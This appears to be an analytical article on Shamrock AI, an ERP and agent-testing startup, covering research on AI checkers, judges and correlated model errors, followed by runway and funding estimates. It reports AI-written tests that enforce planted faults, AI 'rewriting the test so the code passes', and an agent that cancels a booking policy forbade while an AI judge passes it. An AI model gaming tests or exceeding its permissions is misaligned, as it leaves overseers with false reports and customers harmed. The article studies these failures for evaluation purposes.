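The manufacturer could make the checker stricter. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 sets of instructions for an AI proof checker and found that the stricter ones missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. If a stricter migration checker found 97 of the 100 wrong records but also flagged 10 per cent of the correct ones, fewer than one in ten of its 1,087 alarms would be real. Staff who have dismissed 50 false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss a real one too.

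### Where the right answer comes from

A checker can recognize a doubled discount only if it has a test oracle, meaning a source that gives the correct discount. Testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle the test oracle problem. The problem is older than AI, but language models make it easier to overlook because they can always produce a plausible expected value by reading the system under test.

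| Source of the right answer | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The old system | Comparing thousands of prices and balances quickly | It repeats old mistakes and has no answer for processes the company has changed |
| The contract | The terms of one customer | Someone has to find and interpret it, and later changes may exist only in emails |
| A written rule, such as a tax table | Anything a program can calculate | It may be out of date or cover only the common cases |
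| A human expert | Unusual cases and unwritten agreements | Experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree |
| The new system itself | Noticing whether its behaviour changes later | It treats today's faults as correct |

A tester can combine these sources, for example by using the old system to list every difference, then reading the contracts behind the largest ones. Research on AI testing has mostly relied on the program itself. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 methods that use language models to write the expected answers for tests. Of these, 75 per cent give the model the program under test, 30 per cent use a specification and 20 per cent use documentation.

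### Tests written by language models

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. They took 145 past changes to three widely used Python libraries and planted small faults in the code. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some test could detect. Then they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write tests for the changed code, showing it only the faulty version.

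Depending on the library, 8 to 17 per cent of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent exposed the fault. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions, and the others failed on both. In one case the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so that an ordinary request produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

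A test like this causes problems later, when a programmer repairs the fault and the test fails, making the repair look like a new mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests through later changes to the libraries and found that 83 to 91 per cent still accepted their faults at the end. The projects' own tests exposed 36 per cent of these faults in one library but less than 8 per cent in the other two.

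Testing tools are partly to blame because most accept a new test only if it passes on the code they are given. A test that exposes a fault fails, so the tool rewrites it or throws it away. The researchers found the few useful tests only because they kept the failing tests that an ordinary tool would have discarded.

Yackel, Tricentis's marketing head, gave Computer Weekly a very similar warning, that AI is in some cases "effectively rewriting the test so the code passes" instead of checking for the right behaviour. Tricentis plans to sell agents that monitor this, so the warning also promotes its planned product. But sellers of AI-written tests rarely draw attention to the problem, and the experiment on the Python libraries gives good reason to believe the warning.

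A partial remedy is to have the AI work out the right answer without seeing the system it is testing. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tried this with five models on programming exercises. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests it wrote in the same session after producing the faulty code. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Even a deliberately vague description led to better tests than the code did.

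For a migration, this suggests having the AI write down the right price from the contract before it sees the new system's settings. A migration is easier to check than these exercises in one respect, because the tester can also compare the new system with the old one. But even with the better arrangement, three-quarters of the faults went undetected. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, and several of the models were small, so current models would probably do better.

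Names also affect how well models write tests. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), an earlier study of 24 Java projects, reported that models wrote up to 15 per cent more accurate expected answers when the tests used names chosen by programmers instead of machine-made ones. SAP's tables are full of abbreviated German names, such as NETWR for net value, so an AI that reads them without a guide may have a similar handicap.

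### What a knowledge graph adds

A business knowledge graph could be that guide. The best-known evidence comes from 2023, when Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob tested GPT-4 on business questions about an insurance database. GPT-4 answered 16 per cent correctly when it queried the database directly and 54 per cent when it used a knowledge graph of the same data. The next year, Allemang and Sequeda used the graph's definitions to find and repair faulty queries. The share of correct answers rose to 72 per cent, while 8 per cent were "I don't know" and 20 per cent were wrong.

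The three worked for data.world, a company that sold a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph, so they had an interest in the result. GPT-4 is also very old. A current model can probably work out many of the connections by itself, which would shrink the graph's advantage. A buyer could ask Shamrock AI to repeat the comparison with a current model, running the same tests on the same migration with and without the graph.

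Results on answering questions carry over only partly to testing. A model answering "How much did this chain of shops order last year?" has to find the right tables and connect them correctly. A testing agent needs the same skill to get from an invoice to the customer's discount, and a good graph should help with that.

But a tester has to doubt the data that a question-answering experiment assumes is correct. A graph of the new system alone could make an agent better at reporting a doubled discount without helping it notice the mistake. As with the lost discount, the agent also needs a separate source to check the discount against, such as the contract.

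### AI judges

Companies often check an agent's work with an AI judge, a language model that reads a record of what the agent did and marks it pass or fail. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. A judge using the small model GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation and the agent's actions, while a program compared the final database with the correct result.

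The judge gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, so a buyer who tested only for consistency would have thought it excellent. But it agreed with the database comparison on only 56 per cent of conversations, and it passed 92 per cent of those the comparison failed. In one of these, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

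Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations by hand and found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have. Im compared how different checkers handled these 11 and the 55 in which the agent had done everything right.

| Checker | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full conversation | 10 | 1 |
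| GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's written policy | 0 | 40 |
| A fixed rule without AI | 0 | 2 |

The policy made the stronger model so strict that it rejected most of the good work. The fixed rule only checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had happened, yet it caught every forbidden change. Someone had to specify in advance which tasks called for a change, but that is much less work than specifying the whole correct result.

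The rule often misses a type of error that matters a great deal for billing. The labellers found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught only 24. In most of the conversations it missed, the agent was supposed to make a change but got its content or timing wrong. The invoice with the lost discount is this type of error. The order called for an invoice and the agent sent one, so a rule can catch the mistake only if it also checks the price.

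AI judges' results vary a lot from task to task. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested them on research agents' work with planted errors. The best judge reached 54.5 per cent accuracy on tool-use errors and 47.5 per cent on errors in the finished reports. In the comparison of proof checkers, GPT-5.2 missed only 5 per cent of the flawed proofs. One likely reason is that a checker can follow a proof line by line, whereas the evidence that a report or an invoice is wrong is often in another document.

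None of these experiments used ERP software, so their percentages don't estimate how well Shamrock AI's product would perform. But the reasons for the failures also apply to SAP systems, because a tidy invoice can mislead an AI judge as easily as a polite conversation can.

### When several models make the same mistake

A manufacturer worried about the ten missed errors might add a second AI checker, but language models tend to fail on the same cases. If each checker missed 10 per cent of errors independently, both would miss only 1 per cent, or one of the original 100 wrong records.

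Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

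n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Applied to the migration, the same correlation would give two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors a joint chance of

0.10² + 0.56 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.06

of both missing an error. About six wrong records would get past them, not one. The true correlation on ERP data could be higher or lower, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it is zero.

Buying checkers from different companies may not help much. On the same test, Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.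 More accurate models made more similar errors. Shared errors also make AI judges too generous, because a judge that would make the same mistake as the agent marks it as correct.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others outvoted it too often. Voting also cannot help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that none of the models solved. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

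People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The models were older and forecasting differs from bookkeeping, but the gap is large enough to favour a person as the second checker for the most valuable records.

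Making the checkers work differently can also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI translated the same requirement into formal rules twice. When both translations were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2 per cent of the time if they used one formal language and 21.9 per cent if they used two. On another set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. Giving the checkers different evidence might help more. If one checker works from the contract and the other from the old system, a mistake in either source should show up as a disagreement.

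### Reducing and measuring what the checks miss

Fixed rules should check anything a program can calculate. A short program can compare every customer's discount in ECC with the one in S/4HANA, and would find all ten doubled discounts in the example without AI. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model produced data files that looked valid. An automatic check of their structure showed that the model had left out required content without warning.

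Fixed rules are cheap to run and easy to explain to an auditor, but somebody has to think of each rule, and a simple comparison also flags intended changes. AI seems best suited to the remaining work, such as reading contracts and sorting through those flags. Shamrock AI's product would be more convincing if it used AI for that work and left the arithmetic to ordinary programs.

The buyer can measure the checker by planting faults. A tester copies the migrated data, changes 100 records in known ways, and counts how many the checker finds. If it finds 90, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent. The tester should also report each type of fault separately, because a checker that finds all 80 misspelt addresses but only ten of 20 wrong discounts still scores 90 per cent.

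Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Charoosaei and colleagues noticed that many of the faults their AI-written tests caught were obvious and unrealistic. A manufacturer could make its test more realistic by planting copies of mistakes from its own past migrations and invoices, and it should keep the list from the company selling the checker until the test is over.

People should review the cases where the most money is at stake, whether or not the checker has flagged them. For example, the manufacturer might have someone compare new invoices with the contracts of its 200 largest customers. At half an hour each, that would take 100 hours, which is little work for a company with billions in revenue. But this review wouldn't catch a small error repeated across thousands of minor customers, which a fixed rule or a random sample would be more likely to find.

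Human judgement is not fully reliable either. Im's two labellers, reading the same policy, at first agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65 per cent of conversations. After they met to settle the criteria, they agreed on 74 per cent. The billing department would need to decide what counts as an error before it starts reviewing. People also do some checking without noticing. The SiliconANGLE guest column *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026) points out that users in a pilot correct an agent's mistakes as they go, so the agent looks more reliable than it is. It recommends listing everything those users did and assigning each task to a check before the agent runs unattended.

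A release gate keeps a new version of an AI system out of use until it passes a fixed set of tests. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a design with such a gate for financial institutions that use AI to draft reports of suspicious activity. Each new version must pass regression tests against "golden datasets", collections of cases with agreed answers. The design also uses AI judges and a knowledge graph, and keeps people in the process. A manufacturer could build a similar dataset from past orders whose invoices it has confirmed are correct, and test the billing agent on it after every model change.

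A faulty agent can pass such a gate if the reference answers include no customer with a special discount, or if nobody updates them when a contract changes. The gate is also of little use if the project manager can lower the pass mark just before a deadline.

Checks can do harm by blocking legitimate changes. Im also tested gates that inspected each change before the agent made it. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of conversations, and the gates brought no statistically significant improvement. In one conversation, a gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times and then ended the conversation. The AI behind the gate received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. A company should therefore test its gates on legitimate changes as well as forbidden ones before letting them block real orders.

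## Whether a company with $5 million can reach its targets

Good checks for very large companies take people and time, and Shamrock AI has $5 million to pay for them until sales can cover the cost. Nallapati told Business Standard that Shamrock wants roughly 15 customers by the end of 2027, all on the scale of the Fortune 500. Its contracts typically start at around $200,000 a year and can exceed $2 million.

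### What 15 customers would pay

Fifteen customers would pay a total of $3 million a year at $200,000 each, or $30 million at $2 million each. Neither figure is a forecast, because Nallapati gave a range of prices but no average, and the customers would almost certainly buy contracts of different sizes.

Suppose 12 customers pay $200,000 a year, two pay $500,000 and one pays $2 million. Yearly revenue is then $5.4 million, with 37 per cent from the largest customer. If that customer leaves, revenue drops to $3.4 million.

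Revenue in 2027 would also be lower than the annual rate reached by December. If Shamrock AI starts the year with three customers paying $200,000 a year each and adds one at the beginning of every month, it ends the year with 15. The first three pay $600,000 during the year and the 12 new ones pay $1.3 million, so the company earns $1.9 million, not the $3 million that 15 customers would pay over a full year.

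### How long the money could last

A start-up's runway is the time before its cash runs out:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly costs − monthly receipts).

Shamrock AI has not published its costs, so the two teams below are invented. The smaller team has eight people, the median for a seed-stage company in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East according to Carta's *2025 Startup Equity & Workforce Report*. Carta has unusually good data on start-ups because they use its software to record who owns their shares. The larger team has 24 people, slightly more than the median of 21 that Carta's *Data Desk* gives for Series A companies in Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Africa.

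Three-quarters of each team works in India, in line with the company's plan. The calculation also assumes that:

- An employee in the United States costs $20,000 a month. This is Carta's benchmark salary for product roles, $180,600 a year, plus about a third for taxes and benefits.
- An employee in India costs $5,000 a month, which is a guess.
- AI models, cloud computing, travel and everything else cost $3,750 a month per employee.
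- Three existing customers each pay $200,000 a year in monthly instalments, or $50,000 a month in total.

| | Small team | Larger team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in India and the United States | 6 and 2 | 18 and 6 |
| Monthly cost of staff | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Other monthly costs | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Runway with three customers | 100 months | 20 months |
| Runway with no receipts at all | 50 months | About 17 months |
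| Runway with three customers and all staff in the United States | About 36 months | About 10 months |

The small team could last for years on this money, but eight people would struggle to finish the product and look after 15 very large customers. The larger team is more realistic. If most of its staff were in India, the money would last from the announcement in October 2026 until about June 2028, half a year past the target date of the end of 2027. With everyone in the United States, it would run out around August 2027. Basing most of the staff in India could therefore decide whether the company reaches its target date without raising more money.

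That advantage should last. Pave's *2026 Merit Cycle Report* (2026), from a company that sells pay data, found median raises of 9.9 per cent in India and 3.6 per cent in the United States. At the assumed costs of $5,000 in India and $20,000 in the United States, those raises would add $495 and $720, so the gap in dollars would keep growing for now.

The AI bill is harder to predict. Walker (2026), in *State of Startup Compensation Highlights From 1M Employees*, observes that spending on AI use is replacing payroll at start-ups. If Shamrock AI's testing agents cost an extra $50,000 a month, the larger team's runway would fall from 20 months to about 17. Customers can also extend the runway considerably by paying for a year in advance, or shorten it by taking 90 days to pay an invoice.

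New sales would make the money last longer, but 15 customers paying $200,000 a year would bring in only $250,000 a month, and the larger team costs $300,000. The company would need 18 customers at that price, or a few bigger contracts, to cover its costs.

### Other rounds of this size

Endiya and Capria have backed a similar idea in chip manufacturing. *ThirdAI raises $3 Mn led by Endiya Partners and Capria Ventures* (Pathak) describes software that uses equipment logs, sensor data and images to trace factory faults to their causes. Tracing a wrong invoice through a business knowledge graph is much the same task.

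Dodge AI, whose agents resolve problems in ERP systems, is closer to Shamrock AI's market. The Datatech Times' *Dodge AI raises $2.65m from Accel and Google for ERP maintenance* (2026) reported its funding in September. Briter's *Dodge AI* lists only $2 million, from March, which may be an earlier round. Antler's *Founder Stories* says the agents also speed up SAP testing and names Kimberly-Clark and the Indian company Emami as customers. Antler is a venture capital firm where one of the founders was once an intern.

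Qorelo, a Berlin start-up founded in 2025, automates analysis, configuration and documentation in SAP migrations, according to AI World. Pretxt watches agents as they work and steps in when one breaks a company rule. Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, explains that Pretxt's founders avoided AI judges because they considered them slow, costly and too reliant on guesswork. An investor in Pretxt could look at the founders' record at their previous company, where they found serious vulnerabilities in agents from Salesforce and ServiceNow.

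| Company | Main product | Seed or earlier funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge AI | Agents that maintain ERP systems | $2.65 million |
| ThirdAI | Finding the causes of faults in chip factories | $3 million |
| Qorelo | Automating SAP migration work | $3.5 million |
| Shamrock AI | Testing ERP systems and AI agents | $5 million |
| Pretxt | Supervising agents while they work | $5 million |
| Parallel Loop | AI services for medium-sized and large companies | $6.6 million |
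| HelmGuard | Agents for compliance work | $7.3 million |

Shamrock AI's round is large for India. Inc42's *Indian Startup Funding Declines 8% YoY To $11 Bn In 2025* (2025) counted $793 million in seed funding over 433 deals, an average of about $1.8 million. The round is only a little above the median for US software companies, which Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, puts at $4.1 million, with the company valued at $24.3 million. The US figure is probably the fairer comparison, since Shamrock AI plans to put its customer-facing staff in the United States and sell there first.

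### Early customers and richer rivals

Shamrock AI's strongest advantage is its reported customers. If a Fortune 100 company has paid for the product and would recommend it, the next sale should be much easier. The end of SAP's support for ECC also gives buyers a deadline for migrating, an advantage most young software companies lack. Emma Qian, a founder of the SAP start-up Nova Intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that some companies are budgeting over a billion dollars for the migration. A $2 million testing contract would be 0.2 per cent of a billion-dollar budget.

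Large companies still take a long time to sign. If a sale takes nine months from the first meeting and one serious prospect in four buys, Shamrock AI would have to be talking to 48 large companies by the end of March 2027 to add 12 customers by the end of that year. That is eight prospects for each of the six Americans in the larger team, who would also have existing customers to look after. The target looks very ambitious unless the founders already know many of these buyers or several contracts are close to being signed.

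Better-funded companies are approaching the same buyers:

- Nova writes and modernizes the custom code in SAP systems. It has raised more than $40 million, and SAP's venture arm is among its investors.
- Axiamatic sells software to keep ERP projects and other large changes under control. It has raised $54 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.
- Tessera Labs uses AI agents to modernize ERP systems and has raised $60 million. ERP Today's *Can AI Break the ERP Change-Order Cycle?* describes it as entering a market that large consultancies have long dominated.

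Together they have raised about 30 times as much as Shamrock AI. None of them is mainly a testing company, but any of them could add testing to what it already sells. A firm that did so would be checking its own work, so Shamrock AI could try selling to its customers as the outside tester. But a buyer who has just paid for an AI migration may not want a second supplier.

Tessera's experience makes Shamrock AI's higher prices more believable. Doolpa's *Tessera Labs Raises $60M Series A Led by a16z* (2026) repeats Tessera's claim that it signed contracts worth several million dollars a year within 18 months of its founding. But Tessera does much of the migration work itself, and buyers usually pay more for that than for testing.

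Demand after the migrations is a bigger worry. If ten of the 15 customers buy only migration testing and each project lasts two years, Shamrock AI will lose about five customers a year and have to replace them to stay at 15. Kristina Shen of the venture firm Chemistry, Nova's lead investor, told Fortune that the 2030 migration deadline is only a "wedge" and that daily maintenance and development will keep Nova's customers afterwards. Shamrock AI could make a similar case for regression tests, since a company keeps changing its ERP system after the move. But it would then be competing with Tricentis for routine work, and buyers would have no deadline.

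Income from checking agents could replace the lost income, but some of that work is already cheap. Gillin (2026) reports in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* that ZeroDrift charges one cent per check, so a manufacturer sending 20,000 messages a month would pay $2,400 a year. ZeroDrift checks outgoing messages for broken rules, such as a promised investment return, but doesn't look up what a chain of shops agreed to pay for its lamps. Shamrock AI would have to convince buyers that checking against such agreements is worth at least 80 times as much.

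### Raising more money or selling the company

If sales don't cover its costs, Shamrock AI will need another round, and most seed-funded companies don't get one quickly. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) tracks 12,249 seed rounds on Carta. Of the companies that raised seed money in late 2019, 32.6 per cent had reached Series A within two years. The rate has been below 30 per cent for every quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021.

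*Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (Walker, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that half of seed-funded companies eventually reach Series A, and reports that 51 per cent of those funded in 2020 had done so. The 2022 group may have done so badly because it raised money just before the AI boom. *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* (Walker, 2025) shows newer companies moving a little faster, with 12.9 per cent of those funded in the third quarter of 2024 reaching Series A within a year. These are mostly American companies, so the odds for one based in Shillong could be different.

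The company could also run short of time to raise a Series A. Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, found a median of 1.9 years (about 23 months) between seed and Series A. Unless sales grow, the larger team has money for 20 months, and the company would have to start looking for investors well before that money runs out.

Even meeting the target may not impress those investors. In June, Walker discussed an investor who had turned down a founder with $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue and $5 million expected the next year. The investor said this was no longer good enough for a Series A, though Walker noted that other investors might gladly take the deal. Still, 15 customers paying $200,000 each would bring in only $3 million, and they would have to pay an average of about $333,000 to reach $5 million.

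Funding is also going to fewer companies. In *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*, Neville (2026) found that seed funding on Carta fell from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion a year later, while Series A funding held at $12.7 billion. In India, the number of funding rounds fell by 43 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm Tracxn reported by Business Standard (2026). Shamrock AI has already raised its seed round, the stage where American funding shrank most, but it will face strong competition for Series A funding.

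Shamrock could also be sold to a larger company. In September 2025, the network company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which tests and protects AI systems. That November, the security company Zscaler bought SPLX, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. The three acquired companies worked mainly on security, so they are only loosely comparable to Shamrock, which checks invoices and migrated data. Infosys's 2015 purchase of Panaya is closer in subject but much older.

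Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* describes 2025 as a strong year for the number of start-ups sold, although most were small, early-stage companies. Many such sales bring investors little profit. A sale to SAP or to a firm that installs SAP's software could also take away Shamrock AI's main selling point, its independence from the companies whose work it tests.

The investors don't need to think success is likely. American software start-ups recently sold a median of 18 per cent of the company in their seed rounds. If Endiya and Capria together hold that much of Shamrock AI, a sale at CalypsoAI's price would bring them about $32 million. Ignoring later rounds and the years of waiting, a 15 per cent chance of such a sale would be enough to justify $5 million. The round therefore shows that two investors thought the chance was worth that much. They may have seen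 test results or spoken to customers, but they have published nothing from either, so their investment is not evidence that the product works.
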